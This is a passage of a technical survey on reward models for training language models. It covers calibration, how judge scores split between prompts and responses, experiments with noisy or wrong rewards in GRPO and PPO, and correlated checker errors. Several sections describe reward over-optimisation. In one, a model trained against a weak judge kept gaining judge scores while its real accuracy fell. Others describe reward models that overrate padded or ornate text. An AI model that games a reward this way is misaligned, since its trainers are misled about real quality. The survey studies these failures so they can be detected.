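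In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without any comparisons. They took 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations and had a language model classify how satisfied each user seemed in the next message. Their reward model predicts that satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. To test calibration, they converted the gap between two responses' scores into a probability using Platt scaling, which has two fitted constants. They fitted the constants on half the pairs and measured the error on the other half.

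Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained LLM judges to predict the share of people who would prefer a response. A judge that predicts $p$ gets a reward of $1 - (p-y)^2$, where $y$ is one annotator's choice. If 70% of annotators prefer the response, predicting 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, while predicting 1 gives 0.70. Predicting the true share therefore maximises the average reward, even though each training example has a single vote.

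| Scorer | Test | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training as a reward model | RewardBench, quality tiers | 26.7% |
| Ordinal reward model, comparisons only | RewardBench, quality tiers | 10.6% |
| Ordinal reward model, comparisons and tier labels | RewardBench, quality tiers | 5.2% |
| ArmoRM | RM-Bench pairs | 8.8% |
| WildReward | RM-Bench pairs | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B judge, probabilities of answering A or B | Instruction-following pairs | 12.9% |
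| The same, rescaled by one fitted constant | Instruction-following pairs | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B judge, trained with the Brier reward | Instruction-following pairs | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, probabilities of answering A or B | Instruction-following pairs | 21.0% |
| The same, rescaled by one fitted constant | Instruction-following pairs | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, trained with the Brier reward | Instruction-following pairs | 10.2% |

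Figures from different tests are not comparable. For the Gemma judge, dividing by one constant lowered the expected calibration error slightly more than training did. But training gave a better Brier score (0.095 versus 0.122), because the trained judge agreed with the majority 87% of the time rather than 81%.

None of these tests was about creative writing. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and RewardBench is similarly general. The votes on the instruction-following pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, whose categories are factuality, instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. It shows results only for the ten best-calibrated models, so the typical model is probably less well calibrated than these results suggest.

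Perfect preference calibration would not determine the prompt offsets, but it could provide a common unit. If calibration held on each prompt separately, a 1-point gap would mean the same strength of preference for stories as for summaries, and a trainer could compare the spread of scores between prompts. But these tests pool many prompts in each bin, so overconfidence on poems can cancel underconfidence on summaries.

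### Scores and ranks within one prompt

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested rank calibration on a reward model built from PaLM 2, a long-outdated Google model. They had trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons of responses' helpfulness. For each of 10 random prompts, they sampled 100 responses from the language model they planned to train, then plotted each response's score against its rank. With perfect rank calibration, the points would have formed a straight diagonal line. On most prompts they were well off the line, by amounts that varied between prompts.

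An accurate reward model could also produce this result. If 90 of the 100 responses are about equally good, their scores should be nearly equal, even though their ranks are evenly spaced by definition. The variation between prompts matters more for difficulty weights, because a fixed pass mark would fall at a different point in each prompt's score distribution. Ten prompts are too few to show how common large deviations are.

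To correct the scores, Balashankar and colleagues replaced each one with the share of the starting model's responses that it beats, counting ties as half:

$$C(x,y) = \Pr\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The paper estimates this share from 100 stored responses per prompt. By its error bound, every estimate for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true share with 95% probability. With eight responses, the margin would be 0.48.

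The correction removes any offset or stretching, because neither changes the order of the scores, but it also removes the information about difficulty. *InfAlign* proves that, if no two responses tie, the starting model's corrected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. With a pass mark of 0.5, every prompt therefore starts with the same difficulty weight, which is also the drawback of using each group's average score.

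With 0/1 rewards, the spread of win rates within a prompt would still depend on how hard the prompt is. If the pass rate is $p$ and ties count as half a win, a correct answer beats every wrong one and ties with the other correct ones, so its win rate is $1 - p/2$. A wrong answer's win rate is $(1-p)/2$. The average is one half on every prompt, but the standard deviation is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is half the weight GRPO implicitly gives the prompt. With continuous scores and no ties, the standard deviation is 0.29 on every prompt, so neither the average nor the spread shows how hard the prompt is.

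During training, a prompt's average corrected score becomes the current model's win rate against the starting model. This measures progress since the start of training, not competence. The score can stay at 0.5 both on a prompt the model had already mastered and on one where it still does very badly.

The correction did help in PPO training, which it was designed for. It beat existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched them on Reddit summaries, as measured by a larger reward model used in place of human raters.

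### How much of a score depends on the prompt

A more informative audit separates differences between prompts from differences between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026) does this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Three came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's existing reference scores, which are also only a proxy for quality.

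The analysis splits the judge's score $S$ and the reference score $O$ for response $i$ to prompt $x$ into a prompt average and a remainder:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

Over all the responses, the judge and the reference had a correlation of 0.47. Between the remainders, it was only 0.27. The paper doesn't give the correlation between the prompt averages, but one can work it out from the shares of variance:

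$$0.47 \approx \rho_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + 0.27\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho_{\text{between}} \approx 0.53$$

| | Between prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the judge's scores | 74% | 26% |
| Share of variance in the reference scores | 81% | 19% |
| Correlation of judge and reference | about 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Contribution to the overall correlation of 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

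Landesberg focuses on choosing the best of several responses, for which only the within-prompt column matters. The headline correlation of 0.47 is misleading for that purpose because nearly all of it comes from differences between prompts. A difficulty weight, however, depends on those differences. If the averages follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.53 means that the judge puts two random prompts in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judge's averages explain only 28% of the variance in the reference averages.

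Some of the agreement may also reflect something other than quality. Landesberg notes that topic, style and length can move both sets of scores together. For example, if a judge and a reference both gave short responses lower scores, both would make prompts that ask for short responses look hard.

In the same analysis of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems. With 0/1 labels, the between-prompt part is the variance of the pass rates, and the within-prompt part is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate. The difficulty weights also come from $p(1-p)$. On the Arena prompts, by contrast, responses to the same prompt differed much less relative to the differences between prompts. An error in a prompt's average could therefore easily be larger than the differences between responses that the model is supposed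 to learn from.

### Ties, and whether to score or compare

The judge was weak within prompts partly because it used only about 20 different values, although it could give any score from 0 to 100. As a result, 66.5% of pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores.

Ties can also make pass rates sensitive to small changes in the pass mark. If many responses share a score of 85, raising the pass mark from 85 to 86 turns all of them from passes into fails. Landesberg reduced ties by having the judge score each response five times and averaging the results. On 500 prompts, the share with a tie for the highest score fell from 99% to 29%, but the share where the judge chose the best response rose only slightly, from 48.4% to 51.4%.

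Direct comparison worked better. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the same judge which of the two responses was better, and ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. To measure the benefit, the paper uses recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's choices achieve:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

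Recovery rose from 21.1% when the judge scored responses separately to 61.2% when it compared them. In 3,662 pairs, the judge had given both responses the same score although the reference ranked one higher. When it compared the responses in these pairs, it picked a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores didn't show.

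The gain did not carry over to groups of four. In small tests, comparing every pair of responses gave lower recovery than scoring each response separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini (12.3% against 26.2%, on 100 prompts) and for GPT-5 (68.6% against 79.8%, on 40 prompts). GPT-5's separate scores had recovered only 21% on the main benchmark, so recovery depends heavily on the test material.

The choice of judge also matters. On a shared set of 500 prompts, the correlation within prompts ranged from 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, and every judge's overall correlation was higher than its correlation within prompts. The worst result came from the test most like a GRPO group, in which one Llama model wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, the correlation within prompts was 0.29, and recovery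 was 2.2%.

These results give some support to using a judge's average score to estimate a prompt's difficulty and using comparisons to rank the responses, as pairwise rewards do in training. The average score tracks differences between prompts better than differences within them, but a correlation of 0.53 is still a weak basis for deciding which prompts count.

Landesberg also tried the average score as a measure of difficulty, to decide when to consult the reference instead of relying on the judge. When responses tied for the top score, consulting the reference helped more on prompts with low averages, gaining 0.124 where the average was below 0.7 and 0.052 where it was above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average and the top response's lead together explained only 2.8% of the variance in the gain.

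### Why a Bradley-Terry model may behave differently

A judge gets the same instructions and the same 0–100 scale on every prompt, which may help keep its scores consistent across prompts. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no such common scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that its zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. If 74% of the variance in a Bradley-Terry model's scores lay between prompts, that could reflect real differences in quality or only arbitrary offsets between prompts, and a comparison with ratings on a common scale would be needed to distinguish the two.

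Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 responses from different conversations, each labelled by whether the user reacted well or badly. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with a good reaction scores higher than a randomly chosen one with a bad reaction. Since the two responses usually answer different prompts, score offsets between prompts lower the ROC-AUC. WildReward had a significantly higher ROC-AUC than the reward models trained on comparisons.

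The test favoured WildReward, though, because its training data came from the same collection of conversations as the test data, and the same procedure labelled both. Some of its lead may come from predicting these users' reactions better rather than from a more consistent scale. Users also differ in how readily they complain, so the labels don't measure quality alone.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* offers another sign that absolute labels help. Experts selected 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. The ordinal reward model trained only on comparisons generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Training with tier labels moved most scores to 7–9 for the good responses and 1–3 for the bad ones. However, clearly good and clearly bad responses are easy to separate, and a difficulty weight depends mostly on responses near the pass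 mark.

A trainer would want an audit that splits both reward scores and human ratings into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. *Poolwise* (2026) does this for reward models, and also examines whether accuracy within prompts predicts the quality of responses selected across prompts. Its prompt-only condition helps separate the prompt's effect on the score from the response's effect.

### Checking scores against true pass rates

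In mathematics, researchers can compare a reward model's scores directly with how often the language model reaches the right answer. Park and colleagues did this for process reward models, which score a partial solution after each step. People often read such a score as the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. To measure that probability, the researchers cut solutions off after each step, had the same language model complete them many times, and counted the correct answers.

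The scores were usually too high. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of one leading process reward model on MATH500, a standard set of problems, and on harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Model writing the solutions | Success rate on MATH500, one attempt | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
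| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. The MATH500 results fit this well. On AIME, the errors are larger than on MATH500 for every model except the weakest, but they don't shrink as the models get stronger. For example, R1-Qwen-7B has both the highest AIME success rate of the five models and the largest ECE.

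One cause is that the process reward model's input includes the problem and the partial solution, but not which language model will continue. It therefore gives the same score whether a weak or a strong model takes over, although the strong model is more likely to solve the problem.

The researchers then used the scores as a measure of difficulty, to decide how many attempts each problem should get. A model with pass rate $p$ needs about

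$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts to have probability $C$ of at least one correct answer. For $C = 0.99$, this means 7 attempts when $p = 0.5$ and 44 when $p = 0.1$. The process reward model estimated $p$ from the problem alone, and the researchers capped the number of attempts at 64.

With the original scores, every language model averaged about one attempt per problem on MATH500, as if success were almost certain. Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the problems this way, compared with 22.6% with a single attempt at each and 47.6% with 64 attempts at each. A difficulty weight based on the original scores would have treated nearly every problem as mastered.

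Park and colleagues largely fixed this by fine-tuning the process reward model on measured success rates for 500 training problems. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 46.2% of the problems using 64% of the maximum number of attempts. Simpler corrections, which apply the same rescaling to every score, often helped with weak models but usually failed on AIME.

A story reward model has an advantage over a process reward model because it scores finished text, where a weak model's failings are visible. But no one can measure a true success rate for stories, so the scores can't be calibrated against one. Human verdicts on a sample of stories from many prompts could serve instead, provided that people apply the same standard to every prompt.

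### When the model being scored changes

All these audits use a fixed set of responses, and Landesberg explicitly excludes repeated training against the same judge. Like benchmarks, the audits therefore do not cover the new kinds of text a model produces during training.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *CHARM* how this could mislead a trainer. They had five reward models score many language models' answers to 805 questions, then compared the average scores with the Elo ratings that Chatbot Arena computes from human votes. The two agreed well overall, but some language models scored far too high, including a version of Gemma-2-9B that sometimes outscored much stronger models. All the overrated models had undergone preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce responses that people or reward models prefer.

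The researchers added a constant to the overrated model's scores so that its win rate against a second model matched the rate implied by the two models' Elo ratings. They then retrained each reward model on the corrected comparisons. One reward model's accuracy on the chat questions in RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. A trainer could not easily make this correction during a run, because an Elo rating requires many human votes and the model keeps changing.

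This also weakens the argument that offsets cancel when a trainer follows one prompt over time. A constant prompt offset does cancel, but an error that grows as the model adapts to the reward model raises scores just as real improvement would. To tell that error from improvement, the trainer would need people to rate the new responses.

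## Training experiments: what noisy rewards do to learning

Benchmarks and audits measure a reward model's errors on a fixed set of responses. To measure how errors affect learning, researchers use tasks that a script can check. They corrupt the script's scores during training, then evaluate the trained model with the correct scores.

### Noise added on purpose

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested noisy rewards on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 exercises. Each time an exercise came up, the model wrote a group of 16 programs, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results in a group with a fixed probability, making a new random draw for each group. They then scored the trained models on 90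 other exercises, using the true test results. The model scored 48.7% before training.

| Groups inverted | Signal left on average | Score late in training (%) | Difference from the clean runs, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 89.0 | – |
| 10% | 80% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 60% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 40% | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 20% | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
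| 50% | 0% | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss was under one point with up to 20% noise and two points at 30%. The intervals extend to losses of about three points at 20% noise and four at 30%. They reflect only the variation between training runs, all scored on the same 90 exercises, so the uncertainty for new exercises is larger.

The second column explains most of this tolerance. Inverting a whole group turns each reward $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

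$$\mathbb{E}[A_i'] = (1-q)A_i + q(-A_i) = (1-2q)A_i$$

At 30% noise, seven in ten groups push the model the right way and three push it the wrong way, which leaves 40% of the signal. The optimiser rescales the gradients, so learning won't necessarily slow down proportionally.

Part of the reward stayed clean throughout, because the researchers never inverted the −0.25 penalty for responses without a code block. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before finishing its program, so some of the improvement at every noise level probably came from learning to finish.

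Whole-group inversion is also an unusual kind of noise because it leaves difficulty weights unchanged. With 0/1 rewards, it turns a pass rate of $p$ into $1-p$, and the weight $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the same for both. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn when advantages sometimes have the wrong sign, but not what happens when noise distorts the weights.

Noise on individual programs or test results lowered scores more than noise on whole groups. At a 10% noise rate, Qwen3 8B ended at 88.3% with noise on whole groups, 86.3% with noise on individual programs, and 85.2% with noise on individual test results. GLM4 9B ended at 89.5%, 83.5% and 86.4%, respectively. The scores for noise on individual programs and test results come from only one or two runs each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

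It has a plausible explanation, though. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. Inverting the whole group's results gives every program a reward of 0, so the advantages are zero and the update does no harm. If each program's result has its own 10% chance of inversion, all 16 rewards agree in only 19% of such groups. In the other 81%, the update penalises the correct programs whose results were inverted.

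Rad and colleagues tested their theory of noisy verdicts by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Python problems, varying the error rates of the verdicts. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate and fell when it was lower.

Their equations also suggest that rejecting good responses slows the last stage of learning more than accepting bad ones does. If the checker never rejects a good response, the share of bad responses eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as much total training. If the checker rejects even a few good responses, the share eventually falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so the same cut takes ten times as much.

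Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even greater tolerance of noisy rewards in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems and, for some of the problems, inverted the rewards of all four responses. When they did this for 40% of problems, the model's best score on MATH-500, a standard test set, was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training collapsed when they did it for 50%.

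Lv and colleagues chose whole-problem noise because they expected errors on single responses to slow learning without much effect on the final score, but the results on code suggest otherwise. The difference may come from the training method, since PPO learns its baseline from many prompts, while GRPO computes it from a single noisy group.

### Tolerance depends on what the model already knows

In the mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's measured score rose from 5% to 72% with noisy rewards. But *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 40.8% on the same test for apparently the same model before training. Different prompts and ways of extracting the answer probably explain the gap, so much of the rise from 5% may have come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. Measured from 40.8%, clean rewards raised the score by 35 points and noise reduced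 that gain by nearly 4 points, which makes the robustness to noise less impressive than it looks from a 5% baseline.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues supports this reading. Instead of checking answers, they rewarded the model for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that" or "let me check". Its MATH-500 score still peaked at 70.2%, then fell as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. A reward for stock phrases contains no information about the right answers, so it can only have drawn out ability that the model already had. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, had less ability to draw out, and its score dropped to 0% when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

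Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training two models on several tasks with correct, random and incorrect rewards. One task, SynLogic, is a collection of logic puzzles that neither model could solve at first. Another, Operation, is a set of problems about invented rules, which both models often solve when given several attempts.

| Model and task | Before training (%) | Correct rewards (%) | Random rewards (%) | Incorrect rewards (%) |
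|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Correct rewards worked best in every setting. Random rewards gave Qwen more than half of the possible gain on MATH-500 but made Llama worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that bad rewards work only when the model can already do the task, which they measure by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

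A rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. When given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem's text, it completed 40% of the problems word for word. But it completed none of the Operation problems, and random rewards helped there too. The pattern has exceptions. Random rewards also raised Qwen's SynLogic score by nearly nine points, and incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on a fourth task that the researchers class as familiar.

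A small drop in performance under noise can therefore mean that the model had little to learn from the task, rather than that the noise was harmless. On SynLogic, where the model had the most to learn, the result depended almost entirely on the quality of the reward.

### Why correlated errors do not average out

Some of the optimism about noise rests on averaging. If a checker's mistakes on eight rollouts are independent, they should partly cancel in the group's average. Suppose each score has an error with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors on any two responses to the same prompt have correlation $\rho$. The error in the average of $n$ scores then has variance

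$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Larger groups shrink only the term with $1-\rho$. The other term stays, however many responses the model writes.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimated this correlation for rule-based checkers of mathematics answers. In 24,998 groups of eight responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). The table applies the formula to this estimate.

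| Responses per prompt | Error in the average, independent errors | Error in the average, correlation 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00τ | 1.00τ |
| 8 | 0.35τ | 0.77τ |
| 64 | 0.13τ | 0.73τ |

Eight responses whose errors have a correlation of 0.53 give only as much information as about 1.7 responses with independent errors, since $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 1.7$. Increasing the number of responses from 8 to 64 would hardly reduce the error.

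The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, and between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots, intervals and symbolic expressions. Responses to the same problem tend to give their answers in the same form, so a checker that cannot parse that form makes the same mistake on all of them.

The figure of 0.53 probably overstates the effect of shared mistakes. Xin pooled problems of different difficulty, and a checker that errs more often on hard problems would produce correlated errors across the pool even if its errors on each problem were independent. Xin also estimated the figure by comparing verdicts with reference answers, without human labels for whether each verdict was right. The study includes no training runs, and Xin acknowledges that it does not separate shared difficulty from shared answer form.

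Checker errors can still distort difficulty weights substantially when they are concentrated on one problem. Suppose the model solves each of five problems half the time, and the checker wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers. If the rejections are independent and the groups are large, every problem has an apparent pass rate of 0.4 and a weight of 0.49, close to the correct 0.50. If the checker instead rejects every correct answer to one problem and none to the other four, that problem gets a weight of zero and drops out of training, although it is as useful as the rest. More rollouts would not correct the weight, because the checker would reject those correct answers too.

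Correlated errors do less harm to rankings. With continuous scores, GRPO subtracts the part of the error that all eight responses to a prompt share. At a correlation of 0.53, the remaining errors are 0.69 times as large as the original ones. The same reward model could therefore give usable advantages but a badly wrong pass rate.

More training does not remove an error that recurs at every step. Xin, Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic errors by a checker can make training plateau or collapse, and that the outcome depends on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

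### Reward models of 65%, 75% and 85% accuracy

Lv and colleagues also tried real reward models on open-ended questions from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgements about how helpful responses are. They trained one reward model to predict whether a response was the more helpful of its pair, and saved versions that were 65%, 75% and 85% accurate. They used each version to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. They then had GPT-4o compare the resulting models' answers to 200 questions, showing it each pair in both orders.

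The model trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by only 4 percentage points (wins minus losses), a difference that sampling error alone could produce with 200 questions. Its lead over the model trained with the 65% version was 25 points, which is too large for chance. Three graduate students repeated the comparisons and reached similar conclusions.

These results suggest that a reward model is too poor to train on if its accuracy is below a threshold between 65% and 75%. These figures don't apply directly to stories, because accuracy depends on how different the paired responses are. Still, it is worrying that many of the reward models tested on creative writing scored below 65%.

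The variance of the scores also fell with accuracy, from 0.194 for the most accurate version to 0.116 for the middle one and 0.067 for the least accurate, because less accurate reward models give scores closer to 0.5. Razin and colleagues showed that low variance by itself slows learning. Lv and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of accuracy and variance, because it is hard to train reward models to a chosen level of both at once.

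They found a partial remedy. When a response scored below 0.5, they added a small bonus for stock reasoning phrases in the model's private notes, on the assumption that some low scores were mistakes. With this change, the 65% version trailed the original 85% version by 8 points instead of 25. However, the phrases came from mathematics, and no obvious list of phrases would identify an underrated lighthouse story.

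### With and without division by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which in theory enlarges noise when the responses are about equally good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tests this by removing the division. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight rollouts per prompt. The scores came from Athene-RM-8B, a reward model that outputs a single number.

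The repeated comparison used three rewards. The first was the quality score alone. The second multiplied quality by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in no other response in its group. The third multiplied quality by the share of the other responses that a trained classifier labelled as different in meaning. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark that corrects for length, and on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard. NoveltyBench counts how many different answers a model gives when repeatedly asked the same question.

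| Reward | Divides by the standard deviation | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Creative-writing win rate (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Quality | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | Yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × unusual wording | No | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
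| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Leaving out the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 to 5.3 points with every reward. Creative-writing scores rose about seven points with two of the rewards and fell one point with the third. These scores have error margins of roughly three to four points either way, so the two gains are likely but not certain.

The answers also became more varied, but with the plain quality reward this gain was tiny compared with the variety lost through training itself, which cut the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. Rad and colleagues' equations predict this kind of narrowing even with a perfect checker. When several kinds of response are good, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. This hardly matters for mathematics, but a model that writes stories is not much use if it always writes the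 same one.

In mathematics, where a script gave exact rewards of 0 or 1, Li and colleagues report that dividing by the group's standard deviation neither helped nor hurt. They attribute the contrast to noise, because with exact rewards all the variation within a group is real. The contrast fits that explanation but does not prove it, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards varies little between groups with mixed results. The division could therefore not have changed much even if the rewards had been noisy. A cleaner test would add increasing amounts of noise to continuous scores on a single task.

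The ablation also has some bearing on difficulty weights. Without the division, a prompt counts in proportion to the spread of its scores. The better results therefore suggest that, for this reward model, the spread contained some useful information about which prompts to learn from. They don't show whether a pass rate computed from a pass mark would also be useful for this.

### Lowering the weight of doubtful scores

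Leaving out the division treats all the scores in a group alike. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose to reduce the influence of the particular scores that the reward model is least sure of. Their method works as follows:

1. The reward model predicts a range of possible ratings for each response instead of one number. It learns from absolute ratings, and the middle of the predicted range serves as the score.
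2. On held-out examples, the trainer adjusts how wide the ranges must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time.
3. During training, the width of each response's range gives an estimate $\nu_i$ of the noise in its score.
4. The trainer subtracts the average of $\nu_i^2$ from the variance of the group's scores. What remains, $S^2$, estimates how much the responses really differ in quality.
5. Each response gets the advantage

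$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + \nu_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{S}$$

The first factor is close to 1 for a confident score and close to 0 for a doubtful one.

If all the scores in a group are equally noisy, this formula equals the ordinary GRPO advantage multiplied by $S/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Pan and colleagues describe this case as standard GRPO. The multiplier does preserve the relative advantages of responses to the same prompt, but it changes how much each prompt affects training. For three prompts with noise of 0.5 and true quality spreads ($S$) of 1, 0.25 and 0, the multipliers are 0.89, 0.45 and 0, so a prompt with equally good responses no longer affects training. The multiplier therefore does what a difficulty weight should do, without needing a pass mark.

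The method works only if the noise estimate is right, and the published formula seems to overestimate the noise. For a bell curve, a range that contains 90% of cases is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the paper divides the full width by 1.645, which doubles the estimate. In the same example, this doubling would cut the multiplier for the most informative prompt from 0.89 to 0.45, and the prompt with a quality spread of 0.25 would drop out of training.

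The paper's worked example shows another limitation. A prompt asks for a brief, practical tip, and the model writes four responses. A good one scores 8, while a padded one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 by mistake. The four scores average 9, so GRPO gives the padded response an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15.

Suppose the estimated noise is 10 for the padded response and 1 for the other three. The new formula cuts the padded response's advantage to +0.40, but it still subtracts the plain average of 9, which the faulty score has inflated. The good response therefore stays below average, and its advantage falls slightly, to −0.22. Also weighting the average by reliability would fix this.

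The ranges have so far been tested only on prediction. Pan and colleagues ranked test responses by the width of their ranges and checked how well the scores matched the ratings in the half with the narrowest ranges. On HelpSteer, the scores explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best rival methods and 35.7% for a randomly chosen half. On two other datasets the figures were 79.4% against 77.0%, and 98.5% against 95.5%. The widths therefore identify unreliable scores, at least among responses like those in the training data.

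The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better language models, but the experiments section reports no language model training, and the paper leaves broader tests of online training to future work. For now, the evidence is better for leaving out the division. Leaving it out is also simpler and doesn't depend on a reward model giving wide ranges to the scores it gets wrong. If a reward model has learned to favour ornate prose, it may give a bad but ornate story a high score and a narrow range.

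### From code and mathematics to stories

In most of these experiments, the noise was drawn at random each time a program was scored, so a program that got the wrong reward once would probably get the right one the next time. But a reward model that overrates ornate stories does so at every step, and the language model can learn to write them. Plesner and colleagues state that they did not test persistent biases of this kind with their artificial noise.

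They came closer when they replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B ended at 86.9%, only 1.5 points below the clean runs. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores it received from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but more of the programs the smaller judge accepted were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in too many ways to isolate the cause of the different results.

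The run with the smaller judge resembles the over-optimisation of summaries in 2020, where higher scores eventually went with worse texts. Unit tests revealed the decline. Without such tests, someone training on stories with an equally poor judge would have seen only the rising scores. Grading the stories with another language model may not reveal the problem, because the two models could share the same biases. The safest check is to have people compare stories from before and after training.

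Nobody can train a model on correct rewards for stories, so there is no such run to compare against, which also makes a success with noisy rewards hard to interpret. Current language models already write competent stories, so a noisy reward might improve them quickly by drawing out existing abilities, as random rewards did for Qwen in mathematics. That would not show that training on the reward could make a model write better than it already can. In mathematics, a run with correct rewards shows how much more there was to gain.

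Still, a reward model that is right more often than wrong can probably improve the model being trained at first. How long that lasts depends on how soon the trained model starts producing outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

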